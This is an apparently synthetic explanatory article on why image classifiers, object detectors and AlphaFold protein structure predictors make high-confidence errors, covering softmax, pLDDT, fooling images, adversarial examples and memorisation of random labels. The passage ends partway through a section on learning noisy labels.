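# Confident errors in image classifiers and protein structure predictors

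## Confident errors in networks that classify images and predict protein structures

A confident error is a wrong output to which a model assigns high confidence. Four students allege in a lawsuit that in October 2025 a gun detector on a Maryland high school's security cameras flagged a bag of Doritos as a firearm with 90% confidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026). Gopalan and Narayanan's *Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins* (2025) reports that AlphaFold 3, a protein structure predictor, gave high-confidence scores to 82% of a protein that had no fixed shape anywhere along its length in experiments.

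Both systems are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic steps with millions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure tunes these numbers on examples with known answers. Each network returns an answer and a score that people read as a measure of how far to trust it. Matthews explains in *What is Omnilalert?* (2026) that only alerts that reach a set threshold go to the staff of Omnilert, the detector's maker, who review them before the school's security personnel see them. Structural biologists tend to cut away the low-scoring parts of a predicted protein. These filters remove wrong answers with low scores but let confident errors through. In the Maryland case, the students allege that the human reviewers looked at the image and forwarded it anyway.

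### Image classifiers and object detectors

An image classifier receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. Early layers of the network respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine those responses into larger patterns, until the image is represented by a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The final layer computes a weighted sum of that list for each class the classifier can assign. Each sum, called a logit, is the raw score for its class and can be any number, positive or negative.

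A function called softmax then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one. For n classes with logits z₁ to zₙ, the value for class i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)).

Suppose the logits for "dog", "fox" and "cat" are 5, 2 and 1. Softmax gives 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, and people usually call the largest value, 93.6%, the classifier's confidence. Doubling all three logits would keep the classes in the same order but raise the top value to 99.7%, so confidence depends on the scale of the logits as well as their ranking.

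Training gives some reason to treat this figure as a probability. For each training image, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the value that softmax assigns to the correct class, so it falls towards zero as that value nears one. But the formula does not ensure that answers with a confidence of 94% are right 94% of the time. A network is called calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, and this can only be established by counting correct answers at each level of confidence.

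An object detector locates objects as well as naming them. For each of many candidate regions, it outputs class scores and four numbers that define a box around the supposed object. Some detectors apply softmax with an extra class for "background", while others convert each logit separately into a value between 0 and 1. The detector then keeps only the highest-scoring box among any that overlap heavily and drops boxes that score below a threshold, so unlike a plain classifier, it can return nothing. With a lower threshold, a detector looking for guns finds more of them but also mistakes more crisp packets for guns.

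Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare scores without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random frame with a gun gets a higher score than a random frame without one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC measures only ranking. A detector that gave every gun 0.99 and every crisp packet 0.98 would have an AUROC of 1, even though it would be 98% confident that each crisp packet was a gun.

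### How AlphaFold 2 builds a structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids, also called residues, of twenty common kinds. Most chains fold into a particular shape, but some stretches, called intrinsically disordered regions, never settle into one. Determining one protein's shape by experiment can take months or years, and the results go into a public archive, the Protein Data Bank (PDB). AlphaFold 2, which Jumper, Evans and colleagues presented in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021), predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence, usually in minutes to hours.

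The software first searches a database for related sequences from other organisms and lines them up in a table called a multiple sequence alignment (MSA), with one row per sequence and one column per position. The table contains information about the protein's shape because residues that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution. A mutation at one position often comes with a compensating mutation at the other. The network can also use a few known structures of related proteins as templates, if any exist.

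The MSA then passes through 48 blocks of a network that Jumper and colleagues named the Evoformer. Each block updates both the alignment and a table with an entry for every pair of residues. The distances among any three residues must form a possible triangle, so part of the update revises the entry for one pair using the entries for the other two.

The structure module then treats each residue as a free-floating rigid body. All the residues start at the same position and orientation, and the module moves and rotates them until they form a backbone with side chains attached. The output goes back through the network for further rounds of refinement.

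DeepMind trained the network on PDB structures released up to the end of April 2018. It also used an early version of the network to predict the structures of about 350,000 more proteins, kept the high-confidence predictions, and drew 75% of the final model's training examples from them. This made the model considerably more accurate, but any confident error that passed the filter would have become a training target.

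Jumper and colleagues describe AlphaFold 2 as a model that produces the structure most likely to appear in the PDB. This often helps. For example, AlphaFold 2 can correctly fold proteins that only take shape around a haem group, an iron-bearing molecule that is absent from its input. But it could also produce a fold when the conditions necessary for that fold do not hold. Accuracy also drops substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences at a typical position, though the network still returns a full set of coordinates.

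The usual measure of accuracy is the root-mean-square distance, or RMSD. One lays the predicted structure over the experimental one as closely as possible, measures the distances d₁ to dₙ between matching atoms, and computes

RMSD = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n).

Root-mean-square deviation (RMSD) between predicted and experimental atom positions is measured in ångströms (Å), each a ten-billionth of a metre. In CASP14, a blind contest held in 2020 on unpublished structures, AlphaFold 2 had a median backbone RMSD of 0.96 Å over the best-fitting 95% of residues, against 2.8 Å for the runner-up. For comparison, a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. Because RMSD squares the distances, it can be very large even when both halves of a predicted structure are correct but joined at the wrong angle.

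### pLDDT and the other confidence scores

The local distance difference test (lDDT) avoids that problem by never superimposing the structures. As Cazals and Sarti (2026) describe in *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions*, the test takes all pairs of atoms within a set radius of each other in the experimental structure and finds the fraction whose distance in the prediction is correct to within 0.5 Å. It repeats this with tolerances of 1, 2 and 4 Å, then averages the four fractions. For example, a pair 8 Å apart in the experimental structure and 9.5 Å apart in the prediction fails at 0.5 and 1 Å but passes at 2 and 4 Å, so it gets half credit.

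Computing lDDT requires the true structure, which AlphaFold users don't have, so DeepMind added an output head, a small network that takes the 384 numbers the main network produces for each residue and estimates that residue's lDDT. During training, DeepMind computed the correct value from the experimental structure, using one carbon atom per residue. For a new protein, the head's estimate is called the pLDDT (the p is for "predicted") and ranges from 0 to 100. Users sort the values into four bands.

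| pLDDT | Label | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| above 90 | very high | backbone and most side chains close to the true structure |
| 70 to 90 | high | backbone mostly right |
| 50 to 70 | low | a mixture of nearly correct folds and stretches with no predictive value |
| below 50 | very low | coordinates usually meaningless; the region is often disordered |

*Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* (Williams, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a pLDDT cutoff of 70 as the common rule of thumb for usable structure. In *Fold or flop*, Cazals and Sarti count more than 200 million predictions in the public AlphaFold database and report that, for many of the organisms biologists study most, 30% to 40% of residues fall in the two confidence bands below 70.

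On 10,795 chains newer than the training data, Jumper and colleagues found that average lDDT was about one point below average pLDDT, the network's estimate of it, and that the two had a correlation of 0.76. The estimate therefore has little bias but a fair amount of scatter for individual proteins. All of these chains had experimental structures, so the result applies mostly to proteins that fold well enough for someone to have solved their structures. Even predictions in the "very high" confidence band are less accurate than experiments. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* reports that they differ from the deposited structures about twice as much as two high-resolution crystal structures of one protein in different crystal forms differ from each other.

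Because pLDDT concerns each residue's neighbourhood, it can be high throughout a protein whose parts are in the wrong places relative to one another. The predicted aligned error (PAE) estimates errors in relative position. For every pair of residues, it gives the expected error, in Å, in the position of one residue when the predicted and true structures are aligned on the other. The pTM uses the same pairwise estimates to predict the TM-score, a standard 0-to-1 measure of overall similarity. The ipTM restricts the calculation to pairs of residues in different molecules and so rates the interface between them. Long disordered tails can distort both pTM and ipTM, and Williams and colleagues note that these scores work better when the ordered regions are separated from the disordered ones.

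### Generative and non-generative predictors

An image classifier computes one set of scores for each input. AlphaFold 2 similarly computes one structure per run, which *From Hallucination to Reliability* (Rathkopf, 2025) calls a "point estimate". *What AlphaFold 3 struggles with*, part of a course from the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), accordingly classes AlphaFold 2 as non-generative and AlphaFold 3 as generative.

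A generative model draws samples from a distribution that it has learned. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, replaced the structure module with a diffusion module. They added random noise to known atomic coordinates and trained the network to recover the originals. To make a prediction, the module starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, so different starting noise can lead to a different structure. Rathkopf contrasts classifiers, which learn the probability of a label given an input, with generative models, which learn the distribution of the data as a whole. AlphaFold 3 does not fit that contrast neatly because it samples structures for a given sequence, but the sampling is what matters for its errors.

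Every sample from AlphaFold 3 has sharply defined local geometry, even where the network has little information about where the atoms belong. In such regions, AlphaFold 2 often produces wide loops and impossible bond angles that Williams and colleagues call "barbed wire". AlphaFold 3 may produce a neat helix instead. EMBL-EBI advises that, without the visual cue, low pLDDT is the main sign that something is wrong.

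Sampling a model repeatedly does not guarantee varied predictions. The protein cereblon is open when nothing is bound to it and closes around certain drug molecules, but ten AlphaFold 3 samples of the unbound protein were all closed.

AlphaFold 3 is the closest available comparison for its non-generative predecessor, AlphaFold 2. The two have similar main networks, training data from the same archive and confidence heads that predict pLDDT and PAE. Abramson and colleagues had to train AlphaFold 3's confidence head differently because diffusion training covers one denoising step at a time and produces no finished structure to grade. They ran a shortened version of the full procedure during training and taught the head to predict the errors in the resulting structures. Most recent studies of errors test AlphaFold 3 or other co-folding models, such as Boltz-2 and Chai-1, which predict a protein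 together with the molecules bound to it. The findings of these studies apply to AlphaFold 2 only where the error does not depend on sampling.

### What "hallucination" means

In computer vision, "hallucination" first described the deliberate invention of useful detail. Around 2000, Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade developed "face hallucination", which enlarges a blurry image of a face, perhaps 32 by 24 pixels, by filling in detail that faces typically have. Protein designers, including David Baker's laboratory in Seattle, later borrowed the term for a way of inventing proteins. They start from a random sequence and keep the mutations that make a structure predictor return a more sharply defined fold, then produce the protein in the laboratory to see whether it folds.

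"Hallucination" now more often refers to a fault, as it does for the false statements of language models, but authors disagree about which fault. Abramson and colleagues use it for plausible-looking structure predicted in regions that have none. According to EMBL-EBI, most of this false structure has a pLDDT well below 50, so a hallucination in Abramson and colleagues' sense is usually not a confident error.

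Gopalan and Narayanan compared AlphaFold 3's confidence scores (pLDDT) for 72 largely disordered proteins with experimental annotations and counted 22% of residues as hallucinations. That figure is a poor guide to how often AlphaFold 3 is confidently wrong. It includes mismatches in both directions, so a well-ordered residue with a pLDDT below 70 counts even though the error is too little confidence. It also excludes residues known to switch between disorder and order, because AlphaFold 3 may be showing the ordered state. The protein mentioned at the outset belongs to this excluded group. It interacts with small molecules such as ethylene glycol, which AlphaFold 3 cannot represent. Its predicted structure is wrong for the protein alone but may be roughly right for other conditions.

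Rathkopf defines a hallucination as an output of a generative model that unintentionally misrepresents its target because of the generative process rather than faulty data. Confidence is not part of this definition, which excludes image classifiers and seems to exclude AlphaFold 2 as well. Rathkopf rejects the alternative of defining a hallucination as any output that is improbable under the training data, since in science an output unlike anything seen before may be a discovery. That objection is sound, and it is a reason to judge outputs against the protein or the scene itself.

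Williams and colleagues avoid describing low-confidence (low-pLDDT) regions of AlphaFold 2 structures with a word that implies a failed prediction. They speculate that one type of region, barbed wire, is a default arrangement that fills the gap between the parts the network could place, rather than a prediction. Their evidence is that neighbouring residues join with bad geometry and that backbone angles cluster in a narrow band, as they would if the residues had barely moved from a common starting arrangement. They are more certain that the danger lies in plausible structures, including high-pLDDT regions with the wrong fold.

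Here, "hallucination" means a confident error that presents structure or content the input does not support, whether or not the model is generative. A helix predicted with a pLDDT of 85 in a region that is always disordered qualifies, but it would not with a pLDDT of 35. The Doritos alert qualifies if the 90% figure is correct, because the camera frame contained no gun. When a classifier confidently mistakes one breed of terrier for another, calling the error a hallucination would stretch the definition. The distinction is unclear for models that output only a single label.

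Overfitting to noise and memorisation, which both arise in training, are possible causes of such errors. A network overfits to noise when it learns accidental patterns in its training data that do not hold for new data. Abramson and colleagues saw some of AlphaFold 3's abilities peak early in training and then decline. They attributed this to overfitting on the few examples available for those abilities, and responded by changing how often each kind of example came up and by choosing when to stop training. A network memorises when it reproduces particular training examples where the new input calls for a different answer, as when a predictor returns the familiar structure of a protein after mutations that would destroy it. Searching the training set can expose a memorised answer because it closely matches something there, but an answer based on an accidental pattern need not resemble any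 single training example.

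## Why an image classifier can be certain about an image it was never trained to judge

A classifier whose only classes are dog, fox and cat will label a kettle as one of the three. Softmax gives the three classes probabilities that add up to one, so all of the probability goes to wrong answers. The closest the classifier can get to "none of these" is an even split of about 33% each, which is also what it would produce for an animal that looked equally like a dog, a fox and a cat.

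Ordinary training does not teach the network to give kettles an even split either. Every training image shows one of the three animals, and the penalty depends only on the share that the correct class receives. The network's output for a kettle is a side effect of learning to tell the animals apart. Researchers describe inputs like the kettle, which come from a different source or class than the training data, as out-of-distribution (OOD).

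Softmax also ignores the overall level of the logits. Adding the same constant c to every logit multiplies every exponential by exp(c), and the factor cancels:

exp(zᵢ + c) / (exp(z₁ + c) + … + exp(zₙ + c)) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)).

Logits of −5, −8 and −9 give "dog" the same 93.6% confidence as the logits of 5, 2 and 1 in the earlier example. An image that matches all three classes badly can therefore get the same confidence as a clear photograph of a dog if the "dog" logit leads the other two by the same margins. With two classes, the confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−g)), where g is the gap between the logits. A gap of 3 gives 95%, however high or low both logits are.

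### Why confidence can grow far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that in a large family of networks this gap grows without limit as an input moves away from the training data in almost any direction. These networks are built from weighted sums and the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

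Take an input x and note which units receive a positive number. As long as that pattern stays the same, each ReLU either copies its input or outputs zero, so the whole network reduces to one weighted sum per class. The logit for class k is

fₖ(x) = vₖ · x + bₖ,

where vₖ is a list of weights, one per pixel value, and bₖ is a constant. The weights change only when x moves far enough to switch some unit on or off. The network is therefore piecewise linear: the space of possible inputs divides into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own weights and constants.

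Now multiply x by a growing factor a. The point ax moves outwards along a straight line. Each region is convex, which means that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so the path cannot leave a region and come back. Since there are finitely many regions, the path must eventually enter one that it never leaves. In that region, the gap between classes k and l is

a (vₖ − vₗ) · x + (bₖ − bₗ).

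The first part of each class's score, a(vₖ · x), grows in proportion to a, while the second part stays fixed. As a increases, the class with the largest vₖ · x leads every other class by a widening gap, and its softmax value tends to 1.

Suppose there are two classes and the gap between their logits is 0.5a + 0.1, where a is the factor multiplying the input. The confidence is 0.646 at a = 1, 0.994 at a = 10 and 0.99996 at a = 20, although the pattern in the input stays the same. Temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant, only delays this rise. If the logits were halved, the confidence would reach 0.99996 at about a = 40.

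The proof requires every layer to be piecewise linear. This allows convolutions, pooling and the shortcut connections of residual networks, but excludes vision transformers because of their attention and normalisation layers. The proof also requires that no region give two classes identical weights, and Hein and colleagues find it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would break this condition. The result holds for "almost any" x because two classes tie for the highest score in a few exceptional directions. The input must also be free to grow without limit.

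Images do not meet that last condition. Pixel values are bounded, usually between 0 and 1 after scaling, so multiplying a photograph's pixel values by 20 does not produce a valid image. The theorem therefore does not establish how confident a network will be about an ordinary picture of a kettle, or even that it will be wrong with high confidence on any valid image.

Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise by growing factors and recorded the smallest factor at which a classifier's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor ranged from 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits to 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. They then clipped the scaled noise back into the valid pixel range. In each of the four networks they tested, at least 98.7% of the clipped images still received more than 95% confidence. Valid images unlike the training data can therefore receive high confidence,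 although the researchers had to construct these examples.

The result was milder for real photographs. The network trained to read house numbers had an average confidence of 98% on its own test images and 73% on photographs of animals and vehicles. An even split over the ten digits would have been 10%. Confidence still separated the two groups fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.94. But 73% is a bad estimate of the chance that the predicted digit is correct, because none of these photographs is of a digit.

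### Fooling images

The best-known demonstration of the problem, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014), predates the theorem. Nguyen and colleagues used artificial evolution to produce images that people could not recognise but that networks classified with near-certainty. They mainly tested AlexNet, which was trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The evolutionary program kept the highest-scoring image so far for each class. It repeatedly picked one of these images, altered it at random, and let the new version replace the stored image for any class in which it scored higher.

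The researchers represented the images in two ways. In one, each pixel mutated independently, which produced something like television static. In the other, a small network computed each pixel's colour from its coordinates, which produced regular patterns with symmetry and repetition. For a network trained on handwritten digits, both methods reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations. AlexNet was harder to fool with static. Its median confidence was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although it reached 99% for 45 classes. With regular patterns, its median confidence was 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

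Many of the images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved contained a feature that separates one class from the rest, such as red stitching on white for "baseball" or the orange of a starfish against blue water. The researchers had hoped for recognisable images, but the evolutionary algorithm only had to find distinguishing features, not reproduce everything a member of the class has. The researchers' leading explanation is that a classifier divides up the whole space of possible images, and the region it assigns to a class can be far larger than the part its training examples occupy. An image deep inside that region can get a high score without being near any real example.

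Newer classifiers are still easy to fool. In *SPOOF* (2025), Gupta, Adami and Dolson repeated the tests on AlexNet, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, and ran the searches for longer. They also added a simpler attack, also called SPOOF. It starts from a black image, changes one randomly chosen colour value at a time and keeps each change that raises confidence in the target class. The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 classes.

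| Search method | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular patterns, original search length | 90.8% | 51.6% | 79.5% |
| Regular patterns, longer search | 99.2% | 81.8% | 92.4% |
| Static, original search length | 25.9% | 28.7% | 95.1% |
| Static, longer search | 99.9% | 79.5% | 99.5% |
| SPOOF | 96.9% | 98.0% | 99.6% |

AlexNet had seemed to resist static only because the search was too short. With about six times as many attempts per class, its median confidence rose from 26% to almost 100%. ViT-B/16 was the easiest of the three to fool with static, even though the theorem about ReLU networks does not cover it, so piecewise linearity cannot be the whole explanation. Some attempts failed despite the high medians. Mean confidence with SPOOF was 99% on ViT-B/16 but only 75% on AlexNet and 80% on ResNet-50. Gupta and colleagues did not test larger or more recent classifiers.

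All of these images came from thousands of queries to the network under attack, and a security camera is unlikely to record one by accident. Fooling images therefore show that a network can make many confident errors, but not how often it makes them in normal use.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is a valid image with a small, deliberate change, often too small for a person to notice, that flips the network's answer, say from "lion" to "library". The image still shows a lion, and "lion" is still on the list of classes. A fooling image has no correct class on the list, so softmax's forced choice can only produce a wrong answer, whereas the altered lion could still be classified correctly.

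An attacker typically finds the change by computing how the penalty for the correct class responds to each pixel value, then moving every value slightly in the direction that raises the penalty. Each shift has a tiny effect, but the effects add up. Suppose a colour image has 150,000 values, the gap between two logits is roughly linear in them, and the weights have an average size of 0.01. Shifting each value by 0.004, about one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale, can then move the gap by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.004 = 6, which is enough to turn 95% confidence in the right class into 95% confidence in the wrong one.

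*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) reverses the usual adversarial attack by making a large, visible change to a valid image while keeping the network's original answer. On small colour photographs, one network kept every label at almost 100% confidence even when the change was as large as the image content itself. A second, separately trained network recognised only 48.5% of the altered images, and five people in a pilot also did worse than the attacked network. The same amount of random noise cut the second network's accuracy further, to about 15%, so the attack had left some of the original object in place.

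Adversarial training, the standard defence, adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. Borji found that it did nothing to stop the reversed attack. A network trained to keep the label "lion" after small changes to the image has not been trained to drop that label when the lion is gone.

### False objects in detectors

An object detector can mislabel an unfamiliar object even though, unlike a classifier forced to choose a class, it can return nothing. In training, "background" means whatever happens to surround the labelled objects, so a detector trained on road scenes learns that tarmac, walls and sky are background. If its training images contain no horses, it has not been trained to treat a horse as background, and it may label the horse as something else because a horse has legs, a head and an outline that stands out from the road.

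In *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, Lee, Park and Kang (2026) describe a detector that labelled a giraffe as a horse with a confidence of 0.96. They argue that a detector's later layers serve only to separate the known classes, so training does not preserve the information that would distinguish a giraffe from a horse. Their measurements fit this account. Features taken just before the class-specific layers best separated unknown objects from known ones, and features from later layers did much worse.

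An image's background can sometimes be enough to make a network confident. Wu, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* that a detector often reported birds in green, tree-filled scenes that contained none. Maps of the network's internal activity were brightest over the vegetation. They suggest that the detector had learned to treat either a bird's features or its usual setting as enough to report a bird. Activity maps are weak evidence about causes, but other errors fit the same pattern. The detector called a monkey on grass a bird and an offshore drilling platform a boat. Another group of errors came from shape, such as labelling a clothed sculpture of a bear as a person.

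Faster R-CNN, a common object detector design, computes a background score for each candidate box, but the standard procedure ignores that score and reports the most likely object. Wu and colleagues changed the rule to discard any box whose highest score was for background. On road scenes, this raised the share of reported boxes that were correct from 61% to 76% but lowered the share of real objects found from 72% to 64%.

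Object detectors do not draw a box around every unknown object. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) sorted unknown objects by their similarity to the known classes. Detectors were most likely to mislabel similar objects, such as a fox when the known classes include dogs, and tended to overlook very different ones. On one widely used test set, a detector drew no boxes in 59% of the images. A low count of mislabeled objects can therefore mean that the detector is missing objects, which may be as dangerous for a car as mislabeling them.

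### The YOLO study

The paper by Wu and colleagues extends their conference paper from the same year, *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models*. YOLO is a family of fast detectors that process the whole image in one pass. In both papers, Wu and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean a confident but nonsensical or irrelevant prediction on an out-of-distribution input. In practice, they count every box a detector draws on an image containing none of its known classes as a hallucination.

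This count is broader than the definition suggests, and broader than the one used here, because it includes many false boxes that the detector reported with middling confidence. On images of objects similar to the known classes, the false boxes had an average confidence of only 0.46 before any treatment.

The researchers first found two faults in the standard benchmark. Its out-of-distribution (OOD) images are supposed to contain no known objects, but up to 13% of the objects in them belong to known classes. When a detector correctly finds a car in one of these images, the benchmark counts the car as a hallucination. The second fault affects filters, which are separate programs that reject suspicious boxes. Researchers set a filter's threshold to keep 95% of the boxes on familiar images, but some of those images contain unlabelled penguins and camels. Correctly rejecting a camel therefore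 counts as an error, which makes the threshold more lenient. In one test, removing such objects cut the share of false boxes that got past a filter from 54% to 45%. Montoya and colleagues independently found people and dining tables in the OOD images.

As a remedy, Wu and colleagues gathered about 2,000 images of objects that resemble the known classes but don't belong to them. A language model suggested the categories and people checked them. The researchers then continued training the detector on its original data plus these images, with everything in the new images labelled as background. The table shows the number of false boxes for detectors trained on road scenes. "Similar" and "distant" describe how close the unfamiliar test images are to the known classes. The filter compares each object's features with their nearest neighbours in the training data.

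| Detector | Test images | Original | After further training | With filter added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | similar | 701 | 133 | 80 |
| YOLOv10 | distant | 666 | 85 | 47 |
| Faster R-CNN | similar | 2,576 | 394 | 207 |
| Faster R-CNN | distant | 1,634 | 242 | 167 |
| RT-DETR | similar | 3,145 | 967 | 525 |
| RT-DETR | distant | 1,220 | 426 | 240 |

The conference paper reported a similar drop for YOLOv10, from 708 to 145 on similar images and from 641 to 136 on distant ones. Counts depend on the score threshold, so the table is better for comparing a detector before and after treatment than for comparing different detectors.

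Training on the extra images lowered mean average precision by about one percentage point. This measure is higher when a detector finds more real objects and adds fewer false ones. One point is more than it sounds, because YOLOv10 started at only 26.3% on these road scenes. It ended between 24.3% and 25.6%, depending on the extra images. In general, training on objects closer to the known classes removed more false boxes but lowered the score more.

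A targeted version needs very little data. Detectors trained on road scenes marked more than 1,000 false pedestrians in a set of horse photographs, and further training with 100 horse images cut that to about 300. The makers of a gun detector could presumably reduce false alarms from crisp packets in the same way. They would need to check how many real guns the detector missed after the extra training, and other harmless objects might still cause false alarms.

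### Training-time cures and their costs

Nguyen and colleagues added an "unknown" class to try to remove the forced choice, and trained networks to assign their fooling images to it. This failed for handwritten digits. After 15 rounds of evolving new fooling images and retraining on them, evolution still found images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, the median confidence for newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also assigned 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the same kind of pattern generator to the new class, because it had learned to detect the generator's style rather than the absence of an object.

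Gupta and colleagues got similarly narrow protection. After they added a class for fooling images, ResNet-50's median confidence on evolved static fell from 79.5% to 2.6%, but SPOOF still reached 99.7% on the same network when it had three times as many attempts. Gupta and colleagues retrained only the final layer, so retraining the whole network might work better. However, an "unknown" class has to cover everything outside the classifier's list, and any training set contains only a few kinds of such images.

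Another approach keeps the original classes and trains the network to divide its confidence evenly among them when an image belongs to none. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich did this with large collections of real images and called it outlier exposure. Hein and colleagues instead filled half of every training batch with smoothed random noise. In a stronger version, they first adjusted each noise image to raise the network's confidence as far as possible within set limits, then trained on the adjusted image. The table shows the average confidence of networks trained on ten classes of animals and vehicles, where an even split would give each class 10%.

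| Input | Ordinary training | With noise | With adjusted noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test photographs of the ten classes | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Photographs of other objects | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise adjusted to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| Adversarial examples | 100.0% | 100.0% | 63.3% |

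Training on adjusted noise did not reduce accuracy. The error rate was 8.4%, compared with 8.9% under ordinary training. Training did take more computing time, because adjusting the noise added 40 steps per batch. The method lowered confidence on noise and on house numbers. Its main weakness is that confidence hardly changed on photographs of other objects and classrooms, which are the kind of images a camera would be most likely to supply.

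Real or synthetic outliers may be closer to those photographs, but a detector trained on them might learn to recognise where an image came from instead of whether its object is new. Lee and colleagues cite an analysis of VOS, a method that trains detectors on synthetic outliers. In that analysis, VOS lost most of its advantage when the known and unknown objects came from the same dataset.

The theorem about ReLU networks still applies after training on noise. Hein and colleagues could still reach 99.9% confidence by multiplying random inputs by a large enough factor, although training with adjusted noise raised the median factor required from 8.1 to 45.3 for the network in the table.

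A guarantee requires a different design. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum with one term per training image xₗ:

fₖ(x) = Σₗ αₖₗ exp(−γ ‖x − xₗ‖²).

Here αₖₗ is a learned weight, γ sets how quickly influence fades with distance, and ‖x − xₗ‖ is the distance between the two images. Far from every training image, the exponentials all approach zero, and so do the logits, so softmax gives each of the K classes a probability of about 1/K. Hein and colleagues proved how far away an input must be for its confidence to come within any chosen margin of 1/K.

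The guarantee relies on distance between pixel values, which is a poor guide to what an image shows. A dog photographed in unusual light can be far from every training image of a dog and get low confidence for that reason alone. An adversarial example is very close to a valid image, so the guarantee does not apply to it. The formula also needs a term for every training image, which would mean 1.3 million terms per class for ImageNet. Deep networks avoid these problems by learning their own features, but Hein and colleagues called giving them a similar guarantee a very important open problem.

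## How networks learn noise and accidental patterns in their training data

A classifier of dogs, foxes and cats gets a kettle wrong because nothing in its training data resembles one. Other confident errors come from what the training data did contain. If someone mislabelled a few fox photographs as "dog", a large enough network can learn to give those exact photographs the wrong label. If nearly all the cat photographs show cats indoors, the network can learn to use sofas as a sign of cats, which works throughout the dataset but fails on a dog asleep on a sofa. And if the dataset has only one photograph of a hairless cat, the network may learn that image without learning what hairless cats look like in general.

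### Fitting random labels

In the mid-2010s, researchers commonly argued that networks succeeded on new images because their design or training kept them from fitting arbitrary data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, and replaced every label with a random one so that there was no relationship between image and label to learn. They then trained ordinary networks on these data without changing any settings. The table shows results for networks trained without measures to prevent overfitting.

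| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (convolutional) | 1.6 million | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.4 million | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.7 million | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1.2 million | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

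Every network learned almost all of the random labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with true labels. Test accuracy was about 10%, the same as guessing. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on more than a million random labels from 1,000 classes. Networks could also fit labels attached to pure noise, and they began to converge sooner on noise than on randomly labelled photographs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because noise images are easier to tell apart than photographs of similar things.

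"Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" also proves that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can give any labels to any n different inputs of d numbers each. The network uses d weights to compute a different weighted sum for each input. It has n ReLU units, each with a threshold just below one of those sums. The input with the smallest sum activates only one unit, whose output weight is set to produce the desired label. The input with the next smallest sum activates one more unit, whose weight corrects the total for that input, and so on. For CIFAR-10, this takes about 103,000 parameters, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network in the table.

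The experiment undermined several explanations of why networks work on new data. One relied on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models H can match labels σ₁ to σₙ chosen by coin flips, each +1 or −1:

R = E[ max over h in H of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ].

A low value guarantees a small gap between training and test accuracy, but networks that can fit any labels have a value close to 1, which guarantees nothing. Another explanation relied on uniform stability, a limit on how much the trained model changes when one training example changes. This limit does not depend on whether the labels are true, so it cannot explain why the same network gets 86% test accuracy with true labels and 10% without them.

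Deliberate restraints on training did not explain the difference either, because Inception did well without them. Random cropping and a penalty on large weights raised its test accuracy from 85.8% to 89.1%. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that deep networks generalise well on natural data even though the set of functions they can learn in practice is not simple.

Learning random labels also does little to determine how a network classifies new images. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks that had perfectly learned the same random labels still gave substantially different answers on unseen images. It also reports that networks needed fewer presentations of each example as the dataset grew, even when the images were random pixels, which suggests that they did not store each image and label separately.

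### Regular patterns come before noise

Networks tend to learn regular patterns before they fit wrong labels. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues showed this in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) by training networks on partly random labels. Accuracy on correctly labelled new images peaked early, then fell as the networks fitted the remaining training labels.

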